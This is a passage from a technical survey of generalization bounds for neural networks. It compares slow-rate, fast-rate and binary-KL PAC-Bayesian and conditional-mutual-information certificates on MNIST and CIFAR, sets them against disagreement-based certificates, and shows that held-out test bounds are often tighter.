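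For a Gaussian prior and posterior with the same spread, ln(Q(w)/P(w)) has a normal distribution with mean KL(Q‖P) and variance 2·KL(Q‖P). When the divergence is 300 nats, the standard deviation is 24 nats, and a change of that size moves the fast-rate bound by 0.0024 at n = 30,000. When the divergence is 3,000 nats, the standard deviation is 77 nats and the bound moves by 0.0077. This explains why Hellström and Durisi could not distinguish the single-draw bounds from the PAC-Bayesian ones numerically.

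### Information in the losses

Another way to certify a network without noise is to measure how much information its losses, rather than its weights, give about the coins. In the four-image example, suppose that all four possible networks classify all four images correctly. The weights may identify the training set exactly, but the losses are always zero, so they give no information about the coins. If each network is instead right on its training images and wrong on the others, the losses determine both coins.

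Steinke and Zakynthinou call this quantity evaluated conditional mutual information. It is never larger than the version based on weights. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, used it to get non-vacuous bounds for networks trained by gradient descent with a fixed random seed, for which bounds based on weights are vacuous. However, these bounds limit the average loss over many training sets, so they do not guarantee the performance of any one network.

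Later work has mostly refined these averages. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) lists versions that leave out one example or m examples instead of half the data. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) conditions on one part of the larger data set at a time, which gives tighter bounds in some simple cases.

### Where the two bounds cross

Write k for the divergence per example, KL(Q‖P)/n, and ignore the logarithms. With Hellström and Durisi's constants, the fast-rate bound is lower than the slow-rate bound when

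0.795·L̂ + 2.98·k < √(2k).

This is a quadratic inequality in √k, and it holds between

√k = (1.414 − √(2 − 9.48·L̂))/5.96 and √k = (1.414 + √(2 − 9.48·L̂))/5.96.

| Training loss | Fast-rate bound is lower for k between | In nats, for n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.225 | 0 and 6,760 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 and 0.214 | 4 and 6,430 |
| 0.05 | 0.0009 and 0.198 | 27 and 5,930 |
| 0.10 | 0.004 and 0.168 | 130 and 5,030 |
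| 0.15 | 0.012 and 0.133 | 360 and 3,990 |
| 0.20 | 0.033 and 0.085 | 1,000 and 2,550 |

Above a training loss of about 0.21 the square root has no real value, and the slow-rate bound is lower at every divergence.

At the upper limits, both bounds exceed 0.54. This makes them vacuous on a two-class task, so only the lower limits matter there. On a ten-class task, the slow-rate bound can be tighter than the fast-rate bound and still be informative.

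The lower limits exist because γ is fixed at 1.795, which adds 0.795·L̂ to the bound even when the divergence is tiny. With a training loss of 0.10 and a divergence of 30 nats on 30,000 examples, the slow-rate bound is 0.145 and the fast-rate bound is 0.182. A fast-rate bound with γ = 1.1 would be 0.121. The analyst has to choose γ in advance or use a union bound over a short list of values, which adds a term to the bound.

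The limits also depend on the other constants. At zero training loss, using the best λ that Hellström and Durisi's condition allows raises the upper limit from 0.225 to 0.27. If γ stays at 1.795 but λ comes from the exact condition, the upper limit at zero training loss is 0.37, and the fast-rate bound can be lower than the slow-rate bound for training losses up to 0.27.

Including the logarithms slightly helps the fast-rate bound, because the slow-rate bound has an extra ln √n. At a training loss of 0.05, with n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05, including them reduces the lower limit from 27 to 18 nats.

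Hellström and Durisi's 2022 paper adds a binary-KL bound for this setting. It compares the training loss with the average of the training and test losses:

kl( L̂ ‖ (L̂ + test loss)/2 ) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

They state it for the divergence between distributions of losses, but it also holds for the divergence between distributions of weights. Inverting it gives the midpoint of the two losses, from which the test loss follows. The table evaluates all three bounds for n = 30,000 and δ = 0.05.

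| Training loss | Divergence (nats) | Slow-rate | Fast-rate | Binary-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 300 | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| 0.02 | 3,000 | 0.468 | 0.334 | 0.282 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 0.243 | 0.210 | 0.197 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 0.393 | 0.479 | 0.381 |

In the ordinary setting, inverting the binary-KL bound was never worse than using the relaxations derived from it. Here the fast-rate bound has a separate proof and is lower in the first row. Hellström and Durisi recommend computing all three bounds and taking the smallest when the training loss is high. High-probability versions of the three bounds can fail on different data sets, so the analyst should compute each with δ/3, which adds 1.1 nats to the divergence.

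## Slow-rate and fast-rate bounds measured on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Hellström and Durisi evaluated the slow-rate and fast-rate random-subset bounds on the same trained networks, so any difference in the values comes from the bounds themselves. The fast-rate bound tended to be lower on MNIST, and the slow-rate bound was lower on Fashion-MNIST. Both bounds performed poorly for networks trained to very low error, on small training sets, or on random labels.

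### The experiment

The experiments use the two architectures that Dziugaite and colleagues had certified: LeNet-5, with 431,080 weights, and a fully connected network with 837,610. In each run, coin flips select 30,000 of the 60,000 training images, and stochastic gradient descent trains the network on them with the cross-entropy loss. The bounds use the classification error. Each result is an average over ten sets of coin flips.

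The posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. Hellström and Durisi drew five networks from this Gaussian and compared their average training error with that of the trained network. They chose the largest σ with one significant digit that kept the difference within a tolerance, because a larger σ lowers the divergence. The tolerance was 0.05 on MNIST and 0.10 on Fashion-MNIST in most runs.

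They computed the prior's mean by training ten more networks on different halves of the 60,000 images and averaging the final weights. Each half is a block of 30,000 consecutive images, and the blocks start at evenly spaced points from image 1 to image 30,001. Image i forms a pair with image i + 30,000, so every block contains exactly one image from each pair, and the coins could have selected any of the ten. All the networks start from the same random weights.

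Hellström and Durisi chose the prior's spread by first applying the tolerance rule to the averaged weights and all 60,000 images, which gave a starting value such as 0.03. They then considered the 27 numbers with one significant digit that were of the same order of magnitude, one order above or one order below, and kept the one with the lowest bound. The starting value needs no correction because the prior may depend on all the images, but the final selection does because the bound depends on the coins. With 27 candidates and two forms, 54 bounds have to hold at once, so they computed each with δ = 0.05/54, or about 0.0009. This adds ln 54, or about 4 nats, which raises the fast-rate bound by only 0.0004.

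In every experiment the selected prior had the same spread as the posterior, because the networks have so many weights. A prior one step wider on the grid, with a standard deviation 10/9 times the posterior's, adds about 0.01 nats per weight to the KL divergence. Over LeNet-5's weights that comes to about 4,500 nats, or 0.15 per training image, which would add 0.44 to the fast-rate bound.

The resulting numbers are estimates rather than strict certificates, because Hellström and Durisi measured the randomised network's training loss on five draws of the weights and made no allowance for sampling error. With five draws, the usual allowance at a failure probability of 0.01 would raise a measured loss of 0.07 to about 0.75. The five networks probably have similar error rates, so the estimates are probably close, but a certificate would need thousands of draws. The bounds apply only to the loss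 on the 30,000 unused images, and extending them to new images would add about 0.01.

### Which form was lower

The table lists the best bounds alongside those of Dziugaite and colleagues, which Hellström and Durisi read from a graph of averages over 50 runs.

| Data and network | Hellström and Durisi | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.19 | 0.18 |
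| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Hellström and Durisi consider the two sets of bounds indistinguishable given the error bars. Dziugaite and colleagues report a best MNIST bound of about 0.11, so the gap on MNIST may be a little wider than the table suggests. They trained the certified network on all 60,000 images, while the random-subset setting leaves half of them out of training. Both sets of bounds are far above the 0.031 that Dziugaite and colleagues reached on MNIST by training the posterior to minimise a bound.

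Hellström and Durisi attribute the reversal on Fashion-MNIST to high training losses and large divergences. The fast-rate bound penalises both more, because it multiplies the training loss by 1.795 and the divergence per example by 2.98.

For the best bounds, the training loss must explain which form is lower. If the 0.15 on MNIST is a fast-rate bound and is lower than the slow-rate bound for the same network, the formulas from the previous section imply a training loss below about 0.08. If the 0.35 on Fashion-MNIST is a slow-rate bound and is lower than the fast-rate bound for the same network, the training loss must be above about 0.17. The crossover calculation in the previous section implies that a larger divergence favours the slow-rate bound only when both bounds exceed 0.54, and favours the fast-rate bound below that level.

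The tolerance for added noise contributes to the reversal. Noise that raises the training error by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the slow-rate bound and 0.09 to the fast-rate bound, more than half of the 0.15 on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, where the tolerance is 0.10, noise can add up to 0.10 to the slow-rate bound and 0.18 to the fast-rate bound. The slow-rate bound's advantage on Fashion-MNIST therefore comes partly from how the posterior was constructed, not only from the harder images. A fast-rate bound with a smaller factor on the training loss would also have done better there, but Hellström and Durisi used γ = 1.795 throughout.

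### Long training and small samples

In some runs, Hellström and Durisi used a fixed learning rate and momentum, which adds a share of the previous weight update to the current one. The bounds tightened in the first epochs, then loosened as the network's training error fell to about 0.001. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same pattern in their bounds. In both cases, the cause is probably that the prior cannot predict where late training moves the weights.

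When Hellström and Durisi tolerated more noise, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.15 on MNIST and from 0.10 to 0.45 on Fashion-MNIST, the bounds improved but the test error of the randomised network rose. With a tolerance of 0.45, the randomised network may get nearly half of its training images wrong even if the trained network gets almost none wrong. The bound then gives little information about the trained network, which is the one people would want to use.

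Hellström and Durisi also varied the number of training images, n, and stopped training at a fixed training loss, 0.05 on MNIST and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. At small n both bounds were vacuous, although the networks' test losses were close to their training losses. As n grew, the two bounds fell at similar speeds. If the divergence stayed constant, the fast-rate bound would fall much faster than the slow-rate bound. If the divergence grew like n^0.9, quadrupling n would reduce the complexity part of the slow-rate bound by only 7% and the complexity part of the fast-rate bound by 13%. They conclude that the divergence grows almost in proportion to n for these priors and posteriors, so the fast rate gives little benefit in practice.

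### Random labels

Hellström and Durisi tested LeNet-5 on the two-class version of MNIST with a share of the labels replaced by random ones, using a tolerance of 0.10. A random label is right half the time, so with 25% random labels, about one label in eight is wrong. The last column gives the divergence per example, including the small logarithm, calculated here from the published bounds. The slow-rate and fast-rate bounds give the same value in every row.

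| Random labels | Training loss | Test loss | Slow-rate bound | Fast-rate bound | Divergence per example (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.106 | 0.216 | 5.56 | 44.5 | 14.9 |
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.364 | 9.81 | 141.0 | 47.3 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 0.461 | 10.45 | 160.1 | 53.7 |
| 100% | 0.081 | 0.494 | 11.67 | 200.4 | 67.2 |

All eight bounds are vacuous. The fast-rate bound is much looser because it grows with the divergence itself rather than its square root. Hellström and Durisi point out that the bounds still rise with the test loss, and that the slow-rate bound overestimates it by a roughly constant factor of 25.

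A bound ought to be high for a network that has memorised random labels, but these values are far higher than memorisation requires. If the prior were the exact average over all possible coin flips, the divergence could not exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per example. The measured divergences are 21 to 97 times that limit. With the exact average, the bounds in the last row would be at most about 1.3 and 2.2, which are still vacuous but far lower. Most of the excess therefore comes from approximating the average by a single narrow Gaussian around the mean of ten networks. When different training sets lead to distant weights, that Gaussian gives almost no probability to any of the networks that training produces.

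### Information in predictions

Two networks can have very different weights and make the same predictions, and only the predictions affect the error. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a cut-off classifier like the one in the previous section. A training procedure could encode the whole training set in the insignificant digits of the cut-off. Every bound based on the weights would then be vacuous, although the classifier makes no training errors and few test errors.

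Their alternative uses the pairs of the random-subset setting. For each pair, they measure how much the network's two predictions reveal about the coin that decided which image to train on. The bound on the average gap between population and training loss is

average over the n pairs of √(2 × information for that pair).

The information for a pair is at most ln 2 nats. It is zero if the predictions on the two images do not depend on the coin. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that bounds of this type are tightest when the information is measured one pair at a time rather than in larger groups of pairs. The pairwise information is also the easiest to compute, because it involves only two predictions and one coin.

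The bound has to use the predictions on both images. Predictions on the unused images alone are not enough, because a procedure that memorises its training images and gives the same answer for everything else can have a high test error, even though its predictions on unused images never change and so contain no information about the coins. Using only the predictions on training images would make the bound too loose, since anyone who knows the labels of all the images could often work out the coins by comparing the labels with the predictions.

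Estimating the information requires retraining the network many times. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 200,000 weights to tell the digits 4 and 9 apart. For each n, they drew five collections of 2n images and trained on 30 random selections from each, for a total of 150 networks. They fixed the random seed, so the training set determined the weights and weight-based bounds were vacuous. The prediction-based bound was already non-vacuous with 75 training images. Making every layer four times wider, bringing the total to about three million weights, hardly changed the results.

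They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The gap between test and training error was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was also about three times the gap at the smaller sample sizes.

Another comparison used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent that adds random noise at every step. Negrea and colleagues derived a bound for this method that sums a measure of how much the gradients vary during training. On CIFAR-10, their bound was already about 0.45 after one epoch, when the prediction-based bound was about 0.1 and the true gap about 0.02. On the digits 4 and 9, their bound was lower than the prediction-based bound for the first 12 epochs but later rose to very high values.

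Early in training, the prediction-based bound is large although the generalization gap is tiny, perhaps partly because of the estimation method. Sampling noise makes the estimated information positive even when the true value is zero. Suppose that one image's predicted class flips at random, whether or not the image was used for training. With 30 training runs, its pair would still contribute about 0.15 to the average that the bound depends on. Many predictions are unstable in the first epochs, so such contributions add up. Hellström and Durisi (2022) also suggest that overestimated information may explain the loose bounds at this stage.

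### Square-root, fast-rate and binary-KL versions

Hellström and Durisi then replaced the predictions with the losses on each pair. With two classes, the losses determine the predictions, so the information is the same. With ten classes, every wrong prediction has the same loss, so the losses can contain less information about the coins. They proved square-root, linear (fast-rate) and binary-KL versions of the bound. For networks without training errors, they also proved an interpolation version, which divides the average information by ln 2.

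*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) reduces each pair to a single number. In one of its bounds, that number is the difference between the two losses, which is −1, 0 or 1 for classification error. If the network classifies every training image correctly, a non-zero difference shows which image was not used for training, and so reveals the outcome of the coin flip. The average information divided by ln 2 then equals the average population loss, so no tighter bound is possible in that case.

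The loss difference does not work for fast-rate bounds. These compare the test loss with a multiple of the training loss, and the difference between two losses does not determine that quantity. For the fast rate, Wang and Mao instead take one image from each pair and ask how much its loss reveals about whether it was in the training set. With I for the average of this information over the pairs, one of their bounds is

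L ≤ L̂ + 4·I + 4·√(L̂·I).

The table shows the value of each version for an idealised network that makes no training errors and misclassifies each unused image with the same probability. A probability of 50% corresponds to random labels on a two-class task. The calculation assumes the information is known exactly.

| Bound | Unused images wrong 2% of the time | Unused images wrong 50% of the time |
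|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, both losses | 0.020 | 0.500 |
| Interpolation, single losses | 0.020 | 0.623 |
| Binary-KL, both losses | 0.0275 | 0.586 |
| Explicit fast-rate, single losses | 0.0279 | 0.863 |
| Linear with the best constants, both losses | 0.038 | 0.950 |
| Square-root, both losses | 0.167 | 0.833 |

At 2% the square-root bound is more than eight times the true loss, and the linear bound is about twice it. At 50% the square-root bound is lower than the linear one. Hellström and Durisi prove that this reversal happens when the information exceeds about 0.27 nats per pair. No value in the right-hand column is above 1, whereas the weight-based bounds on random labels reached 11.67 and 200.4.

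In Hellström and Durisi's experiments on the digits 4 and 9, every network had zero training error with 75, 250 and 1,000 training images, and the interpolation bound was the tightest. With 4,000 images, some networks made training errors, so the interpolation bound no longer applied. The binary-KL bound was well below the square-root bound at all four training set sizes and on CIFAR-10.

Hellström and Durisi repeated the digit experiment with half of the labels random and then with all of them random. The networks still reached zero or near-zero training error, and the bounds gave what they call somewhat reasonable estimates of the test error. They also varied the network's learning rate, width and depth, and the bounds correctly identified the settings with the lowest and highest test errors. The differences were easy to see with 75 images but small with 4,000.

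Wang and Mao added versions in which a variance or sharpness term replaces part of the extra training loss. Their sharpness is an averaged form of the flatness in the bound by Yang and colleagues, from the section on the fast-rate derivation. On MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, these versions were clearly tighter than the binary-KL bound, while the explicit fast-rate formula above was slightly looser than that bound. Most of the gain probably comes from better constants rather than the new terms. If every network has a training loss of 2%, the variance term saves at most 0.0004 times a constant. When the training loss is zero, the single-loss versions multiply I by 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, while the explicit formula multiplies it by 4.

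The same versions also reduced the early-training problem with Langevin dynamics. In Wang and Mao's MNIST experiment, the specialised bound of Negrea and colleagues was lower only before the fifth epoch.

### When the training loss is high

Wang and Mao tested the bounds on synthetic data with overlapping classes, where no classifier can fit the training set. With two classes, the square-root bounds were tighter than the binary-KL bound, and their variance bound was slightly tighter still. With ten classes, the binary-KL bound was vacuous at every sample size, and only one bound, a square-root bound, was non-vacuous at all of them. The sharpness bound became competitive above 50 examples. The square-root form also did better on Fashion-MNIST at the higher training loss.

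Hellström and Durisi likewise report, from a numerical comparison, that the square-root bound is tightest when the training loss and the information are both large. Their comparison assumes the same information for every pair. Under that assumption the claim cannot be right, because Pinsker's inequality, which they use elsewhere in the paper, implies that the binary-KL bound is never above the square-root bound.

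The square-root bound can be tighter than the binary-KL bound when the information varies between pairs, because it takes the root for each pair before averaging, while the binary-KL bound averages the information first. With a training loss of 0.25 and an average information of 0.01 nats, the square-root bound is 0.391 and the binary-KL bound is 0.379 if all pairs have the same information. If a tenth of the pairs hold all the information, the square-root bound falls to 0.295 and the binary-KL bound stays at 0.379. Such concentration is plausible for image data, since a few ambiguous images may account for most of the predictions that depend on the training set.

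### Limits of these bounds and later work

The tight results above all bound an average over many training sets. Hellström and Durisi also prove slow-rate and binary-KL versions that hold with high probability for the actual training set. These depend on the information in all 2n losses jointly, and a few dozen retrainings cannot estimate the joint distribution of thousands of losses. They also cite a proof that pair-by-pair versions of these bounds are typically loose. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024), which continues Wang and Mao's line of work, also lists the lack of a high-probability guarantee among its limitations.

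Wang and Mao also describe a theoretical limit of their bounds. In stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner minimises an average of convex losses, Haghifam and colleagues constructed problems whose gap between population and training loss shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Almost all existing information-based bounds fail to shrink in at least one of these problems, and so do Wang and Mao's.

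The trade-off between the forms reappears in recent extensions. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) studies K clients, each with n examples, that train a shared model. Its square-root bounds shrink like 1/√K + 1/√(Kn). Its fast-rate bounds shrink like 1/K + 1/(Kn), but they multiply the clients' average training loss by a constant, so the faster rate appears only when that loss is small. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* compares its bounds on simulated data, where one is tighter than three earlier bounds. Another, which conditions on one example at a time, tends to tighten in one of the simulations as the number of left-out examples grows.

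## Comparing a certificate with a held-out test

Whether a certificate of 3% is a strong or weak result depends on which network it covers and on what a plain test on held-out examples would have guaranteed.

### Which network the certificate covers

The basic theorem covers the randomised network, and the single-draw versions cover one draw from the posterior. The trained weights without noise can behave very differently from either. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 67%, compared with about 95% for the same architecture without noise in their main experiments.

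Derandomisation turns a guarantee for the randomised network into one for a fixed classifier. The simplest method bounds the error of the majority vote, which gives each image the label that the posterior's networks choose most often. If the vote is wrong, the right label has at most half the votes, so the randomised network is wrong on that image at least half the time. The vote's error is therefore at most twice the randomised network's, so a certificate of 0.0279 becomes 0.0558. In practice the vote usually makes fewer errors than the randomised network, so the factor of two is pessimistic.

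Viallard and colleagues, in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, certify a single draw w with a different measure of complexity. The usual single-draw bound contains ln(Q(w)/P(w)), which changes with every draw and makes a noisy training objective. They replace it with a Rényi divergence, which depends only on the two distributions. The Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂, is the logarithm of the average of Q/P under Q, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm. With it, the bound is

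kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) ≤ (D₂(Q‖P) + ln(16√n/δ³)) / n.

For two Gaussians with the same spread, D₂ is twice the KL divergence. With a training loss of 0.02, a KL divergence of 300 nats, 30,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.062, compared with 0.047 for the randomised network.

Neither method covers the trained weights themselves. To reach those, an analyst can measure how often two networks disagree. A network f can be wrong only where another network h is wrong or where the two give different answers, so

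L(f) ≤ L(h) + the probability that f and h disagree.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, only images that neither network trained on.

### Certificates for unmodified networks

*Bound to Disagree* (February 2026) builds on this inequality. It trains a second network, the surrogate, whose error is easy to certify, and counts the unlabelled images on which the surrogate disagrees with the network of interest. The table gives the resulting certificates at 99% confidence for a convolutional network on MNIST (test error 0.50%) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (test error 5.84%).

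| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayesian bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |

On MNIST, the PAC-Bayesian surrogate had a certificate of 2.28%, and its disagreement with the other network added the remaining 2.55 points. Its divergence from the prior was only 4.7 nats, so training changed it little after pretraining on 20% of the images. The random-subset surrogate did best because its certificate comes from a test on examples it had not used and contains no complexity term.

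Göring and colleagues use cross-validation instead of a separate surrogate. They split the training images into five parts, train a network on four of them, and build a nearest-neighbour classifier on its last hidden layer. This classifier gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features. They add up three rates: how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the fifth part, how often it disagrees with its network on that part, and how often that network disagrees with the network trained on all the data. They measure the third rate on the standard test images, without using the labels. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Allowing for sampling error raises this to a certificate of 12.4%. On MNIST, the best certificate is 2.6%.

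The nearest-neighbour classifier loosens this certificate. Testing the network directly on the fifth part would replace the first two rates with a single rate no larger than their sum. Göring and colleagues keep the two rates separate because they use them to diagnose the network's internal representation.

Their comparison with earlier work uses figures copied from the original papers. They list Dziugaite and Roy's certificate of about 17% next to ten-class results, although that certificate is for the two-class version of MNIST. They also call 2.6% comparable to the tightest known MNIST certificate, which they give as about 2.3%, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached 1.55% with a convolutional network.

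Two other papers claim to certify a trained network from its own training examples, without a surrogate or held-out data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* divides the space of possible examples into regions. Its bound is the training error plus a term that depends on the number of examples, the number of regions and how the examples are spread over them, but not on the network. It assumes only that the examples are independent and the loss is bounded, and it allows the network to depend on the examples. Its best-known result is a certificate of 0.3 for a Vision Transformer, an image classifier, with a validation error of 0.2 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

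This bound cannot be valid for a network trained on the same examples. With 1.2 million images spread evenly over 100 regions, its added term is about 0.3 at 98% confidence. A lookup table that stores every training image with its label and mislabels any other image has no training errors. The bound therefore limits the table's error on new images to about 0.3, but the table gets all of them wrong. The proof probably goes wrong where it fixes the trained network but still treats the training examples as independent draws. *Bound to Disagree* evaluated this bound as a baseline and reported values of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error of random guessing.

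*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, from October 2026, reports certificates of 8.8% to 10.3% on MNIST for five networks and 16.1% for a linear classifier. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions, in this case distributions of data. Training turns each data distribution into a network, so a prior and posterior over data distributions give a prior and posterior over networks. The certificate is a slow-rate bound, and its divergence is computed by counting the images in 256 cells.

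For all six networks, the certificate is exactly 8.70 points above the training error. The cells don't depend on the labels, so shuffling the labels would not change this added term. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on coin-flip labels, and it was wrong on half of new images. A similar added term would give that network a certificate of about 9.4%.

The error is that the paper uses the 256-cell divergence, but the argument requires the full divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. The 256-cell version is only a lower bound on the full divergence. With the paper's smooth base distribution, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior gives each training image a positive probability and the prior gives any particular image zero probability.

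The baseline in the same paper is also weak because its prior has a standard deviation of 1 for every weight, while its posterior has a standard deviation of 0.048. For the largest network, with 4.2 million weights, this difference in spread contributes about 10.7 million nats to the KL divergence and accounts for nearly all of the reported bound of 947%. A prior with the same spread as the posterior would remove that contribution.

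### The held-out alternative

To certify a network by a held-out test, an analyst runs it on m examples that played no part in training and counts the errors, k. Since the network does not depend on these examples, there is no divergence to pay for. Three bounds are common:

- Hoeffding, the first section's guarantee for one fixed network: L ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).
- Binary-KL, also called the Chernoff bound: kl(k/m‖L) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, inverted as before.
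- Binomial: L is at most the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability δ or more.

For 200 errors on 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound gives 0.0322, the Chernoff (kl) bound 0.0236 and the binomial bound 0.0225. With no errors, Hoeffding's bound gives 0.0122 and the other two give 0.0003. Hoeffding's bound and the slow-rate bound are both loose because they use the variance of a fair coin flip. The binomial bound uses the exact distribution of the number of errors, so no valid bound based on that number alone can improve on it in general.

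The images that the two disagreement methods treat as unlabelled come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a 100-class version of CIFAR-10), so their labels are known. The table gives an estimate of the binomial bound for the same number of images at the same confidence, assuming the network's error on them equals its published test error.

| Source and data | Test error | Published certificate | Binomial bound, estimated |
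|---|---|---|---|
| *Bound to Disagree*, MNIST | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| *Bound to Disagree*, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
| Göring and colleagues, MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.7% |
| Göring and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.1% |

The disagreement methods are therefore useful when extra images are available but their labels are not. If the labels exist, a direct test gives a much tighter bound.

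Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared 14 published PAC-Bayesian certificates with held-out test bounds. The certificates all used data-dependent priors and came from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For each one, they calculated the binary-KL test bound that would have resulted if the examples reserved for the PAC-Bayesian bound had served as a test set. The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. The table shows six of these cases, at 96.5% confidence.

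| Data | Reserved examples | PAC-Bayesian certificate | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 1,840 | 0.140 | 0.0941 |
| Bioresponse | 1,500 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 18,000 | 0.1667 | 0.1560 |

Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated these held-out bounds by inserting published test errors into the formula; nobody ran the held-out tests. They describe the bounds as applying to the prior's mean, a single network trained on the first part of the data. For the two MNIST networks in the last comparison, though, the errors they used, 0.0202 and 0.0104, are those of the randomised network after PAC-Bayesian training. The prior's mean could have a somewhat higher error, but the held-out bound would still be tighter unless that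 error exceeded about 2.5% on the reserved images for the fully connected network, or 1.4% for the convolutional one.

They also count 18,000 reserved CIFAR-10 images, although the 50,000 training images would leave 15,000. Correcting this would raise the held-out bound by less than 0.001.

For the same error on the same examples, the held-out bound is always lower than the binary-KL certificate, because K contains the divergence and a larger logarithm. PAC-Bayesian training on the reserved examples helps only if it lowers the error enough to offset both terms. The Electricity result must come from a difference in the measured errors. A certificate of 0.223 with 18,124 examples requires an error of at most about 0.21 on the reserved examples, whereas the held-out bound used the test error of 0.221.

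### How much the prior has to know

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove that, with the best possible posterior, a PAC-Bayesian certificate depends only on what share of the networks drawn from the prior make no training errors, 1% training errors, and so on. This holds for any bound that depends on the posterior only through its average training loss and its divergence from the prior, as the slow-rate, fast-rate and binary-KL bounds do.

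Networks with equal training error are interchangeable in the bound. Shifting probability between them leaves the average loss unchanged, and the divergence is smallest when the posterior divides probability among them in the same proportions as the prior. The number of weights therefore matters only through the spread of training errors under the prior. This may explain why Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the divergence did not grow with network size, although their Gaussian posteriors are not optimal.

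The theorem also applies to random labels. If a prior gives the same distribution of training errors for real and shuffled labels, the best certificate is the same for both. A good certificate on real data therefore requires a prior that favours networks that fit real labels.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate how strongly the prior must favour networks with low training error on a data set the size of MNIST. For a certificate of 1.5% at 96.5% confidence, the prior must give a probability of more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error below 1.65%. To show that this is hard to meet, they imagine a prior whose networks sort the images perfectly into 20 clusters, two per digit, and then label each cluster at random. This prior gives networks with such a low error a probability of only about 10⁻²⁰.

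This requirement comes from a slow-rate bound, and it is much weaker for the binary-KL bound. Even with no training errors, a certificate of 1.5% requires the divergence and the logarithm to total at most 27 nats under the slow-rate bound, compared with 907 nats under the binary-KL bound. In the cluster example, a posterior concentrated on the correct labelling has a divergence of 20·ln 10, or 46 nats. This gives a slow-rate certificate of 2.2%, which misses the target, and a binary-KL certificate of 0.09%. A prior with 40 clusters per digit would give a divergence of 921 nats and a binary-KL certificate of 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would require less of the prior, but they do not calculate how much less.

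### Whether the bounds explain generalisation

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a certificate with a data-dependent prior confirms that a network generalises but does not explain why. The prior's mean must already do well on new images, and a narrow prior keeps the posterior close to it. Lotfi and colleagues similarly object to data-dependent priors because most of the learning happens while fitting the prior, a stage the bound does not cover.

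One argument for PAC-Bayesian certificates is that a held-out test removes examples from training, which matters most when data are scarce. If ten of 30 examples are held out and the classifier makes no errors on them, the test guarantees only that its error is below 26%, at 95% confidence. Foong and colleagues studied this case in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, using simulated one-dimensional classification tasks where they could optimise both the prior and the form of the bound. PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test bound, but the sharpest test bounds still gave better guarantees. In the comparison by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, the held-out bound was also tighter on the data sets with only 1,500 to 4,500 reserved examples.

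With larger data sets, an analyst can test a network and then retrain it on all the data, but the test result does not apply to the retrained network. The disagreement term of Göring and colleagues extends the result to the retrained network if unlabelled images are available.

A certificate can also guide the choice of settings without a validation set, as it did when Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks. A held-out test can do the same with only a slightly looser bound. Choosing the best of 600 networks on 10,000 held-out examples requires replacing δ with δ/600, which raises the binary-KL test bound from 0.0236 to 0.0267 at an error of 2%.

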